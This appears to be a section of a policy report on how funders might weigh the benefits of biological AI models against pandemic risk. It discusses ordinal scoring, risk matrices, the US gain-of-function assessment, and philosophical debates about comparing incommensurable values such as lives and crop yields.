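In agriculture, *Discovery of deaminase functions by structure-based protein clustering* (2023) describes how Huang, Lin and colleagues used AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, to search a family of enzymes for better gene-editing tools. One enzyme they found edited DNA efficiently in soybean plants, where earlier editors of the same type had not worked. Plant scientists usually report such results as the percentage of plants or DNA sites edited. Farmers care more about yield in tonnes per hectare, and a more efficient editor is still several steps from increasing it.

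Much simpler predictive models have produced benefits measured in crop yield. Beyene, Semagn and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic gains in grain yield through genomic selection*, used statistical models of genetic markers to choose which maize plants to breed. Under drought, the resulting hybrids yielded 7.3% (about 0.18 tonnes per hectare) more than hybrids from conventional pedigree breeding. This is a good example of a marginal benefit because the breeders measured the gain against the method they would otherwise have used.

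In environmental work, Lu, Diaz and colleagues (2022) used a neural network trained on protein structures to improve an enzyme that digests PET, the plastic in drink bottles and food trays. Their paper, *Machine learning-aided engineering of hydrolases for PET depolymerization*, reports that the new enzyme almost completely broke down untreated plastic from 51 used products within a week. Laboratories usually measure the share of plastic broken down in a given time, but a recycler would want to know the cost per tonne.

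A model probably doesn't need data on dangerous human viruses to help edit soybeans or break down plastic, so it would keep those benefits if that data were filtered out. The benefits therefore do little to justify including the data, but they are a good reason to build a filtered model rather than none.

Reviewers of animal experiments have tried to score several kinds of benefit together. *A scoping review of ethical decisions and decision tools for experimental animal protocols* describes a scheme by Stafleu and colleagues that gives health interests up to 10 points, and economic and knowledge interests up to 5 each. A better maize crop would get some points under this scheme. But the scheme sets the maximum for health at twice that of the other interests before anyone has assessed the size of the gains. Until there is a good reason to convert benefits to a common scale, a reviewer should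 record each in its own unit, such as deaths prevented, tonnes per hectare or tonnes of plastic.

### Promised and realized benefits

Developers tend to promise cures, but most studies measure much earlier steps in developing them. Hanke and colleagues' example of an antibody against flu comes from real research. *Atomically accurate de novo design of antibodies with RFdiffusion* (Bennett, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes designed antibody fragments that attached to their targets, including a flu protein, in the way the model had predicted. Most of the first designs bound only modestly, and the team had to improve some of them in the laboratory.

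In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) used AI to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of them worked, and a mixture of the new viruses overcame three *E. coli* strains' resistance to the natural virus. This could eventually help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Hanke and colleagues mention the same work because it raised concerns about people using similar methods on viruses that infect humans. They also cite a 2026 paper in which a genomic language model designed working genes that don't exist in nature.

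The best evidence of benefits across many users concerns AlphaFold 2. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found in a 2025 analysis that researchers who used the model increased their submissions of new experimental protein structures by more than 40%. That is a substantial gain for biology, but nobody knows how many of these structures will lead to a treatment.

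None of these studies measured an improvement in anyone's health, which is unsurprising for such recent work. A reviewer can instead note the furthest stage that comparable models have reached: prediction, laboratory test, animal study, clinical trial or routine use. The developers should then have to explain how they would complete the remaining stages.

The promised benefits of research can go unchecked for a long time, as older work on pathogens shows. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022) concluded after a decade of debate that nobody had adequately verified what benefits this work had brought to society. *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics*, written by critics, examined a list of achievements that defenders of gain-of-function research had compiled. It found that no experiment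 on the list that created or enhanced a potential pandemic pathogen had led to a product approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Product approval is a fair test of claims about vaccines and drugs, but it is less fair to Casadevall and colleagues' main example, because a warning that bird flu can adapt to mammals would never become an approved product.

Reviewers also need to apply the same standard of evidence to benefits and harms. Most of the harm in a risk score is potential harm, so a reviewer who counts all of it but only counts benefits that have already happened will reject nearly everything new. The opposite error, accepting every promised cure but requiring proof of misuse, leads to approving nearly everything.

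Lu and Lewis (2025) argue in *Governance strategies for biological AI* that calling biological AI models "dual-use" encourages governments to concentrate on preventing the worst outcomes, and to treat benefits mainly as something that safeguards should reduce as little as possible. They want governments to pursue the benefits as well, by funding work that the market neglects, such as new antibiotics and treatments for extremely rare diseases, and by paying for large shared datasets and training.

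Their article argues for investment. It doesn't measure what the models have achieved or show that any particular risk is worth taking. But it does expose a weakness in the available indicators. A new antibiotic may save many lives, yet it could score poorly on products to market because companies invest little in drugs they don't expect to profit from. A reviewer should ask whether a low score reflects a small need or a weak market. If the market is the problem, a funder may be able to fix it.

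Lu and Lewis also want governments to set up systems to monitor benefits, which would give reviewers evidence they currently lack. Funders could start small by recording each promised benefit with a date and a unit of measurement, then checking it when the date arrives. A funder that had approved twenty models on the promise of faster vaccines would then know how many had produced that benefit, and could discount the next such promise accordingly.

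## Combining the scores by formula

A reviewer who has scored a model's risk and its benefit will probably want to put the numbers into a formula. There are five obvious candidates:

- Subtraction takes risk away from benefit, so anything above zero counts in the model's favor.
- Division puts benefit over risk, so anything above one counts in its favor.
- A weighted sum multiplies each criterion by a weight, adds up the benefits and takes off the risks.
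- A product multiplies scores together, as risk assessors often do with likelihood and severity.
- A colored grid has one score on each axis and a color for each cell, usually green, yellow or red.

All five turn any pair of scores into an answer. Whether the answer means anything depends on the kind of scale behind the scores.

### Which arithmetic a scale allows

The usual classification of scales comes from *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), which sorts them by how much someone can change the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, records only order, so the labels 1, 2, 3 work as well as 1, 10, 100. An interval scale also has equal steps, but its zero is a convention. The gap between 10°C and 20°C equals the gap between 20°C and 30°C, but 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as weight or a count of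 deaths, also has a true zero, so only the size of the unit is arbitrary.

Any formula can be tested by making a harmless change to the labels. If that changes which model comes out ahead, the result came from the labels.

| Kind of scale | Example | What can change freely | Formulas that still rank models the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Severity from "very low" to "critical" | The labels, if they keep their order | The colored grid |
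| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | The zero and the size of the unit | Also subtraction and weighted sums, if the scores share a unit or the weights convert one into the other |
| Ratio | Deaths, tonnes of maize | The size of the unit | Also division and products |

The grid passes because relabeling a level doesn't move a model into another cell. But its problems start with the choice of colors, which somebody still has to make.

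Dividing benefit by risk requires both scales to have a true zero, but they don't need to share a unit. Models ranked by tonnes of maize per expected death stay in the same order if the maize is measured in kilograms. The ratio can't show whether any of the models is worth building, because a ratio above one means nothing when the units differ. Subtracting risk from benefit can show that, but only if both are measured in the same unit.

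Very crude formulas work well when applied to suitable numbers. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, predicted whether couples were happy by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recounts that 28 of 30 happy couples had more sex than arguments, and all 12 unhappy couples had more arguments than sex. Dawes also reports that dividing a firm's assets by its liabilities correctly classified 80% of 60 firms as solvent or soon to be bankrupt, while bank loan officers got 74% right. Sex and arguments are both counts, and assets and liabilities are both in dollars, but grades for risk and benefit are neither counts nor amounts in a shared unit.

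### Models A and B

Suppose model A scores 3 for risk and 5 for benefit, and model B scores 1 for risk and 2 for benefit, on scales from 1 to 5. Subtraction favors A and division favors B. The scores are ordinal, so a reviewer could just as well use other labels for the five levels:

| Labels for levels 1 to 5 | Winner by benefit minus risk | Winner by benefit divided by risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for both scores | A (2 against 1) | B (2 against 1.67) |
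| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 for risk only | B (1 against −95) | B (2 against 0.05) |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 for both | A (9,900 against 9) | A (100 against 10) |
| 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 for both | A (2 against 1) | A (1.15 against 1.09) |

The facts about both models are the same in every row. A is both more beneficial and riskier, so the order of the scores doesn't determine which model is better, and a reviewer can always find labels that favor either one. If A had been more beneficial and less risky, every choice of labels would have favored it. With purely ordinal scores, a formula is therefore reliable only in easy cases like that, which a reviewer can decide without it.

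The powers of ten are probably more realistic than scores of 1 to 5, since outbreaks can differ in size by a factor of ten thousand. Subtracting the 1 to 5 scores would make sense if each level stood for ten times as much as the one below, and level 1 meant the same amount of harm or good on both scales. Subtraction would then amount to dividing the real quantities, so A's result of 2 would mean that its benefit is a hundred times its risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes a car-safety standard that works roughly this way, adding up ranks for severity, exposure and controllability, each on a logarithmic scale. Before a review could use this method, someone would have to define the levels as quantities, such as deaths.

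### Weighted sums and products

When scores are added or subtracted, a good score on one criterion makes up for a bad score on another, even if the bad score stands for a catastrophe. If risk is subtracted from benefit, a model that scores 5 on both gets zero, and so does a harmless but nearly useless model that scores 1 on both. A funder who saw only the totals would treat a model that might cause a pandemic as no worse than one that would waste money.

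Extra criteria can make this worse. The RAND tool that Hanke and colleagues recommend adapting has at least five benefit factors. Suppose a reviewer scores each factor from 1 to 5, adds the scores, and subtracts a single risk score on the same scale. The benefit total would be at least 5, which is the highest possible risk score, so no model could score below zero.

Weights can correct the imbalance, but people often misread them. A weight sets an exchange rate, so a weight of 5 on risk means that one more point of risk cancels five points of benefit. A reviewer might instead choose 5 because risk seems five times as important as any one benefit. The rate is the same all along the scale, so going from 1 to 2 on risk counts as much as going from 4 to 5, even if the step from 4 to 5 is the difference between a regional outbreak and a pandemic. Swing weights, which depend on how far each criterion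 moves between its worst and best levels, are a more careful way to set the rate.

Double counting a factor gives it extra weight that nobody chose. Suppose a vaccine-design model scores 5 for health gain and 2 for speed, while a diagnostic model scores 2 and 4. The vaccine model wins by 7 to 6. The reviewer then adds technology readiness, which mostly repeats speed, and gives the vaccine model 2 and the diagnostic model 4. The diagnostic model now wins by 10 to 9, though the reviewer has learned almost nothing new. Krisper points out that two strongly correlated factors carry no more information than one alone. The reviewer should merge such factors or split one weight between them.

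Multiplying scores makes it harder for a good score to cancel a bad one. If a reviewer turns risk into a safety score (6 minus risk) and multiplies it by benefit, a model with 5 for both benefit and risk gets 5, while a model with 3 for both gets 9. But if any scale starts at zero, a single zero makes the whole product zero. A reviewer who gave a model behind managed access a zero for accessibility would calculate zero risk, no matter what the model could do or how easily its weights might leak.

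Products of ordinal scores can also put things in the wrong order. In an example from Krisper, a car leaks half a liter of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 liters every six months. On four-point scales, the car gets 2 for size and 3 for frequency, which makes 6. The plane gets 4 for size and 1 for frequency, which makes 4. Yet the plane leaks 200 liters a year and the car only about 26. (Krisper puts the car at about 100, which understates the error.)

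Scores should be multiplied when several things all have to happen. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) divides a biological attack into six steps, from forming the intent to releasing the pathogen. The chance of the whole attack is the product of the chances of each step, given the steps before it. Nobody has good figures for those chances, so experts rate them low, medium or high. If "low" means 1% and "medium" means 10%, a model that moves one step from low to medium makes the attack ten times as likely. If "low" means 0.01% and "medium" is still 10%, it makes the attack a thousand times as likely. Walsh concludes that a risk manager who doesn't know the size of the change will struggle to judge whether it is acceptable.

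### Cox on colored grids

Risk assessors in many fields use a risk matrix, a color-coded grid of likelihood against severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that the colors are often a poor match for the underlying risk, meaning likelihood multiplied by severity.

The simplest problem is range compression, where very different risks end up with the same rating. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). People add to the problem by clustering their answers on a few points of the scale. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post on project management, cites an analysis by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard in which 75% of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4, so the scale had barely more than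 two levels in practice.

A matrix can also reverse the order of two risks. Krisper repeats an example from Cox that uses a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency, so the machine with the bigger spill gets the higher overall rating, even though the other machine spills more in total, at 52.5 pounds a week.

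Better coloring can't remove these errors completely. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why. On a plot with severity along the bottom and likelihood up the side, each from 0 to 1, points with the same risk form a curve that slopes downward, because a less likely event has to be more severe to carry the same risk. The borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so they can't follow the curve. Wherever a green cell shares a border with a red one, some points in the green cell are riskier than some in the red.

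Cox therefore proposed three conditions a matrix should meet to avoid the worst mistakes. Every red point should be riskier than every green one, a small change should never turn green straight into red, and equal risks should get the same color as far as the grid allows. For three colors on a 3×3 grid, only one scheme meets these conditions. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red, and the rest are yellow.

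The bottom row holds the least likely events, and it has to be green all the way across, even at the worst severity. This is mathematically sound, because the row includes events with almost no chance of happening. But a pandemic that someone caused with the help of a particular AI model would probably fall in that row too, and would be rated green despite its severity. Levels that rise in tenfold steps help, since they separate a chance of one in a hundred from one in a million, but someone still has to estimate which is right.

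Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst events are also the rarest. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example, in which likelihood and severity always add up to a fixed number. Suppose that number is 0.75 and a 2×2 grid divides low from high at 0.5. An event with 0.375 for both is low on each axis, so the matrix rates it green, and its risk is 0.14. An event with a severity of 0.7 and a likelihood of 0.05 is rated yellow because its severity is high, but its risk is only 0.035. Every yellow event in this example is less risky than every green one, so the matrix gets all of these comparisons wrong, while a coin toss would get half of them right.

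Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in real data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, so Cox's condition held. The matrix still put its green and yellow infections in the right order, although the risks within green alone varied a thousandfold. The team found a reversal only after adding artificial data points that fitted the same trend. The test was not very strict, because the team rated severity themselves, but it suggests that worse-than-chance results are less common in practice than the theory might imply. Vatanpour and colleagues would still use matrices to inform decisions, but would not let a matrix decide on its own.

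A reviewer might instead draw a grid with risk on one axis and benefit on the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* guidance allows a single matrix for different kinds of loss if people can consider them in common terms, such as money, and a grid that trades deaths against crop yields must meet at least that condition. Many models will also lie along the diagonal from low on both to high on both, because risk and benefit so often have the same source. Most designers would color that diagonal yellow, which leaves the hard cases undecided.

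### The record of simple scores against experts

The alternative to scoring is usually an expert who reads the file and forms an overall impression, and simple scores have a good record compared with that kind of judgment. The problems above would be a strong reason to abandon scoring if the alternative were accurate measurement.

Dawes compared people's predictions with those of linear models, which are just weighted sums. A "proper" model has weights that a statistician has fitted to past outcomes. An "improper" one has weights from somewhere else, and the simplest version makes them all equal. The figures below are correlations with the actual outcome, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship:

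| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, with Illinois students as judges | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, with Oregon students as judges | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

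Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and usually beat the fitted weights too. The comparison is imperfect because the judges in the two Illinois rows were graduate students and the admissions committee's figure in the last row rests on only 23 cases. But Dawes had been asking critics for years for a study in which expert judgment beat a statistical formula that used the same information, and he knew of none. In *Robustness of equal weights*, Cook (2013) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's later summary that equal weights are likely to do as well as fitted ones on new cases.

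Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features the doctors had recorded did predict survival. This suggests that in a model review, biologists should score the separate criteria and a fixed rule should combine the scores.

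Many statisticians also think people take Stevens's rules too strictly. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) argues that forbidding methods by scale type doesn't work, because researchers have often got useful results from "forbidden" methods. Stevens admitted this and allowed a "pragmatic sanction" for averaging ordinal scores. The average is wrong only to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal.

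But these defenses rely on checking results against experience. A researcher can find out whether a formula predicted students' grades, but a funder can't test one by approving a hundred risky models and counting the pandemics that follow. The steps on a severity scale are also very unequal if each one represents a tenfold increase in severity.

Dawes's finding that weights hardly matter depends on the criteria not being negatively correlated. Suppose two reviewers use two standardized criteria, X and Y, and one gives X double weight while the other gives Y double weight. If X and Y are unrelated, their totals still have a correlation of 0.8, so the reviewers will mostly agree. In general, the correlation between their totals is (4 + 5*r*) / (5 + 4*r*), where *r* is the correlation between X and Y. It drops to 0.5 when *r* is −0.5 and to zero when *r* is −0.8.

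For a biological AI model, X could be benefit and Y safety. A more capable model is often more useful and less safe, so *r* may well be negative. Two reviewers who score every model identically but disagree about the weights could rank the models in very different orders. Using equal weights wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because that is also a judgment about how much each score should count.

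The example in Dawes's paper closest to a risk-benefit review concerns police bullets. In 1974, the Denver police wanted hollow-point bullets, which they thought would stop an attacker more effectively. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the bullets would cause far worse injuries. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on three criteria: stopping effectiveness, serious injury and harm to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how to weight the criteria, so the researchers weighted them equally. The highest-scoring bullet was more effective than the standard one and less likely to injure people, and the city adopted it.

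This is good evidence for separating factual questions from value judgments, but weaker evidence for equal weights. The two kinds of harm were almost perfectly correlated, so harm effectively received two thirds of the weight. The new bullet was also better than the old one on every criterion, so it would have scored higher under any sensible weights. Hammond and Adelman succeeded largely because they found an option that avoided the trade-off. A reviewer may be able to find one too, such as a version of the model that keeps most of the benefit and loses most of the risk.

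### Uses that suit an ordinal composite

An ordinal composite is good enough for deciding which models to examine first. Mistakes matter less at this stage because a fuller review can still correct them. A fixed rule is also fast and treats similar proposals alike. Hanke and colleagues suggest a free "quick scan tool" with risk-benefit scoring that developers could use for a first pass. The Ministry of Defence also describes the risk matrix as a screening tool.

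A composite score also helps reviewers check their consistency. If a new model scores better than one that the same funder approved last year, but the reviewers want to reject it, they should be able to explain why. If they have a good reason that the criteria miss, the criteria need revising. Because the rule is written down, an applicant can also see which score or weight decided the result and contest it, which is much harder when the decision rests on an overall impression.

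Before relying on a ranking, a reviewer should recalculate it with other reasonable weights and with labels spaced further apart at the top of the risk scale. The formula is safe to use for ranking models that keep their place, but any that move, as A and B did, need a closer look. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) recommend this kind of sensitivity test for composite indicators, and advise using them together with the separate scores behind them.

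An ordinal composite is not a sufficient basis for approving a high-risk model, because the decision depends on how much risk is acceptable for a given benefit, and the scores don't contain that information. It also can't show how much to spend on safeguards. Cox found that the categories in a risk matrix can't be used to allocate resources effectively, since they don't show how much risk each measure would remove. A funder can't add up composites across a portfolio either. According to the international risk standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, no particular number of low risks amounts to a medium one, so ten models rated green could together carry more risk than the funder would accept from any single model.

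Even in triage, a large benefit can offset a severe risk in the combined score, so a model with the top risk score should get a full review regardless of its combined score.

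## Whether such different gains and harms fit on one scale

From 2014 to 2016, the US government tried to weigh the benefits of gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger properties, against the chance of a pandemic, but it never measured the two on one scale. That effort is the closest real precedent for reviewing a biological AI model.

### The gain-of-function assessment

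In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government paused new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS, although none of the accidents had involved such work. The government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) how to judge future proposals. NSABB (2015) drew up a framework for a risk-benefit assessment, and the National Institutes of Health hired Gryphon Scientific to carry out the assessment for $1.1 million, according to CIDRAP News' *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*.

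For laboratory accidents, Gryphon modeled the chance that someone gets infected, the chance that the outbreak escapes local control, and the consequences if it spreads globally. It then compared each modified strain with a natural one in the same accident, so most of its results were multiples. For example, a modified bird flu might be ten times as risky as the wild version.

NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working group's draft, explains why multiples of risk were hard to use. A tenfold increase in a tiny risk may not matter, while a small increase in a large one may. The multiple also depends on the comparison strain. Gryphon compared modified pandemic flu with the 1918 virus and found that no modification greatly increased the risk, because the 1918 virus is already so dangerous. In the minutes of its January meeting,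 NSABB (2016) recorded a different comparison from Steve Eubank of Virginia Tech, who said the chance of an accident with such a virus is infinitely higher in a laboratory that does the work than in one that doesn't.

Gryphon would have given absolute figures if it had had the data. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) report in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that human error dominated the risk, but the Gryphon team found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories and had to use rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States also didn't know how many high-containment laboratories it had. Without absolute numbers, they write, the debate kept returning to how much baseline risk was acceptable.

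The estimates for deliberate misuse were weaker still. Gryphon modeled how far an outbreak would spread once an attacker had infected one person or ten, but it could not estimate how likely such an attack was. Its analysis of the misuse of published information, the closest parallel to misuse of an AI model, was entirely qualitative.

To assess the benefits, Gryphon reviewed the literature, interviewed researchers and asked which benefits only gain-of-function work could bring. The clearest case was experiments that help seasonal flu vaccine strains grow in culture. Another was making coronaviruses cause disease in laboratory animals so that scientists can test treatments. Gryphon found few unique benefits for pandemic flu. It didn't estimate how likely any benefit was or how many people it would help. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert then at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center,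 told the board that the benefits were overstated and mostly reflected the opinions of people who favored the research. Gryphon replied that it had tried to interview both sides, but few researchers who used only alternative methods had responded.

The board therefore had the risks as multiples and the benefits as a list. Its working group praised the assessment as thorough but said that it did not present risks and benefits in comparable terms, and that nobody could use it to compare them directly for a given project.

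### Eight principles

NSABB recommended funding a proposal only if it met all of eight principles, rather than trying to fix the comparison between risks and benefits. The research should have scientific merit, and the pathogen it creates should be one that could arise in nature. No safer method should answer the same question equally well. The institution should be able to do the work safely, share the results and accept continuing oversight. The work should be ethically justifiable. Finally, the benefits to society should justify the risks, which the draft takes to mean that the benefits should generally match or exceed the risks.

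This structure avoids one fault of a weighted sum, in which excellent science could make up for a laboratory that can't handle an accident. But the last principle still requires someone to weigh risks against benefits, and the board gave no method for doing so. The draft links that principle to expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, but adds that a strict calculation is probably impossible.

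According to NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016), the working group considered listing studies that should be off limits but preferred principles because they were more flexible. The board unanimously approved the draft with a few minor edits, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*.

Epstein points out that the 2024 policy still required the benefits to justify the risk but dropped a safeguard that had stopped researchers from building a pandemic pathogen that would otherwise probably never have caused a pandemic. Reviewers could apply that safeguard without weighing benefits against risks, so dropping it made the weighing more important.

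### Comparing without a common unit

A reviewer could lack "comparable terms" for two reasons. The gains and harms may not be commensurable, meaning no common unit measures both. Or they may not even be comparable, meaning nobody can rank one option as better than, worse than or equal to another.

The second problem is much more serious. People rank things without a common unit all the time. Preventing a million deaths is better than raising one farm's soybean yield by 1%, and we can see that without converting yields into deaths. A reviewer can settle lopsided cases the same way, but cases in which neither option clearly outweighs the other are hard.

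Reviewers may be unable to say which of two models is better even when the two aren't equally good. Suppose a funder can afford only one of two models. One would speed up a vaccine but add a little pandemic risk. The other would help breeders raise maize yields in droughts, with almost no risk. After a long discussion, the reviewers can't say that either is better. The maize team then finds a way to make its yield gain 1% larger. If the two models had been exactly equal, this improvement would make the maize model better than the vaccine model. The reviewers still can't say that it is, so the two models were not equal.

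Rabinowicz recounts the philosopher Ruth Chang's version of what philosophers call the small-improvement argument. Two artists work in different fields, and neither is better than the other. A third artist is slightly better than the first, but still isn't clearly better than the second.

In practice, the argument has a serious weakness. Reviewers may hesitate simply because they don't know the facts, and an extra 1% of maize wouldn't change that. To check, a reviewer can suppose that the vaccine model will prevent exactly 3,000 deaths and cause exactly 100, and that the maize model will yield exactly 500,000 extra tonnes. If the choice becomes easy, the reviewers lacked evidence and should look for more. If it stays hard, the difficulty is about value, and philosophers disagree about what that means.

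The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that two options may be incomparable, meaning that there is no truth about which is better and they aren't equal either. Reasons can rule out bad options without settling the choice among the rest. On this view, a reviewer who reaches that point with two models should stop refining their scores, because more evidence won't produce a ranking. *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* (Hsieh, 2007) argues that people can still justify a choice between incomparable options, even on grounds acceptable to those who think justification depends on comparing them. But if the evidence can't rank the models, the reviewer's expertise gives no special authority to pick one. It would make sense to pass both to someone who answers to the public, with a note that either is defensible.

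Chang thinks the options are comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called "on a par". To support this, Chang would start with a maize model so weak that it is clearly worse than the vaccine model, then improve it one kilogram of maize at a time. Chang argues that one small change of a single kind can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so every maize model in the chain is comparable with the vaccine model, including the hard case in the middle. Since that model isn't better, worse or equal, it must stand in some fourth relation to the vaccine model.

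Critics dispute the argument's use of small steps. *Parity and Comparability* objects that the principle about small changes may assume what Chang set out to prove. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, compares the argument to the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, though removing all of them does. Elson argues that "is comparable with" is vague in the same way, so a chain of small steps proves nothing. Chang foresaw this objection and denies that the argument depends on vagueness.

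If Chang is right, a funder facing two options on a par can commit itself to one kind of value, for example by becoming a funder that puts food security first. That commitment gives it a reason to treat the next such case the same way, which a coin toss would not.

John Broome thinks that the comparison is only vague, just as the point at which a man losing his hair becomes bald is vague. On his view, it is indeterminate whether the vaccine model is better than the maize models in the middle of the chain.

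Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. If the middle of the chain were a zone of truly incomparable models, its edges would surely be blurred, since no single kilogram of maize could move a model into or out of the zone. A maize model in the blur at the upper edge would definitely not be worse than the vaccine model, but it would be indeterminate whether it was better. Broome holds that when one side of a comparison has something in its favor and the other has nothing, the first is better. The maize model would then be better, which contradicts the assumption that this was indeterminate. A zone of incomparability therefore can't have blurred edges, and since its edges clearly would be blurred, Broome concludes that there is no such zone.

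*Incommensurability and Vagueness* casts doubt on Broome's argument and offers a formal model that allows for both vagueness and different kinds of incomparability. *How It All Relates* also rejects the argument but reaches a conclusion close to Broome's, holding that no hard case involves incomparability or parity. In some hard cases one option is better or the two are equal, while in others it is vague which of these holds.

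On Broome's view, a reviewer should draw a line somewhere within the vague range and apply it to everyone, as lawmakers do with the age of adulthood. In practice, that means writing down a range of acceptable exchange rates between, say, maize and lives. If the decision is the same across the whole range, the vagueness doesn't matter. If it changes, the funder has to pick a rate and use it for later applicants too. Some funders will be surer of their rates than others. *Risk Evaluation for Identification and Intervention in Dual Use Research of Concern* (Jones, DeMenno and colleagues, 2016) presents a toolkit for choosing a portfolio of research projects, with two optimization models to suit different levels of certainty about priorities.

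A reviewer doesn't have to decide which of the three views is right, because under all three, a more precise score can't settle a truly hard case and a lopsided case still has a clear answer. Under any of them, a series of choices can also go wrong even if each one looks acceptable. For example, a funder might plan to support the maize model with good security monitoring, then switch to the vaccine model because it can't rank the two. A year later, it might switch to the maize model without monitoring, which it can't rank against the vaccine model either. The funder now has a worse version of its original plan. It can prevent this by keeping a record of rejected options and comparing each new plan with all of them.

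### When one value outranks another

Some people would object that lives and maize are easy to compare, because lives always matter more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two versions of this idea from the philosopher James Griffin. In "trumping", even the smallest amount of one value is worth more than any amount of the other. In "discontinuity", enough of one value is worth more than any amount of the other, but a little of it may not be.

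Trumping, where any chance of a death outranks any harvest, is too strong for a funder, because it would rule out funding even ordinary farming, in which tractors kill people. Discontinuity is more plausible. On this view, a few expected deaths might be acceptable for a very large gain in crops, as they are for farm machinery, but no harvest would make up for a pandemic that killed fifty million people. That last claim needs qualifying, since a large enough harvest can prevent a famine and so save lives too.

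### Money, healthy years and ecosystems

Economists usually compare different gains by converting them into money. For deaths they use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk, not on the worth of any particular person's life. The US Department of Transportation's figure was $13.7 million in 2024. Roughly speaking, if 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average.

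Valuing deaths by what people would pay to reduce their risk works well for road barriers, which change small, separate risks, but less well for pandemics. At $13.7 million each, fifty million deaths would come to $685 trillion, roughly six times what the world economy produces in a year. Nobody could pay that, so the figure no longer reflects what people would pay. The method also leaves out other harms, such as closed schools and failing governments. And because willingness to pay rises with income, applying the method strictly would count a death in Malawi as a much smaller loss than a death in Norway. A funder assessing a global risk should use one value for everyone and state that it has done so.

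Health economists often count healthy life-years instead. One common version, the quality-adjusted life-year, multiplies each year by a weight between 0 for death and 1 for full health, so ten years at 0.7 count as seven. This measure includes illness as well as death, and it gives more weight to deaths that come earlier in life. If 1,000 people die with 50 years each ahead of them, they lose 50,000 years before any adjustment for health, compared with 10,000 if they each had 10 years left. That difference matters for a pandemic like the one in 1918, which killed many young adults. At the board's January meeting, the law professor Alta Charo said that a pandemic among people of working age would also do more economic damage than one among the old.

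But the same arithmetic gives less weight to saving people who are old or disabled, which many people find unfair. Life-years also leave out everything other than health, so a tonne of maize counts only if someone estimates how many people it saves from malnutrition.

Maize at least has a market price. The drought-tolerant hybrids described earlier yielded an extra 0.18 tonnes per hectare, which would earn a farmer $36 more per hectare at an illustrative price of $200 a tonne. The extra grain may be worth far more than $36 to a family that eats its own crop in a drought year.

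Cleaner rivers and soils mostly have no price, so economists value the services an ecosystem provides. For an enzyme that digests plastic, a reviewer could count the savings on clean-up or the extra income from fishing and tourism, or could ask people what they would pay for a cleaner river. What a town spends on clean-up may have little to do with how much damage the plastic does. Surveys can pick up the value people place on wildlife they will never see, but the answers often barely change when ten times as many animals are at stake. None of these methods counts a harm that nobody has noticed yet, or any value a species has apart from its value to people.

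A reviewer who expresses gains and harms in money should show the physical quantities next to the total. If a crop model looks better than a vaccine model only because of the price of maize, the funder needs to know that.

### Lives on both sides

For many biological AI models, converting benefits and harms to a common scale may be unnecessary, because the main benefit is a vaccine or a drug, the main harm is a pandemic, and both change the number of people who die. On that view, only the gains to farms and the environment differ in kind from the effects on health.

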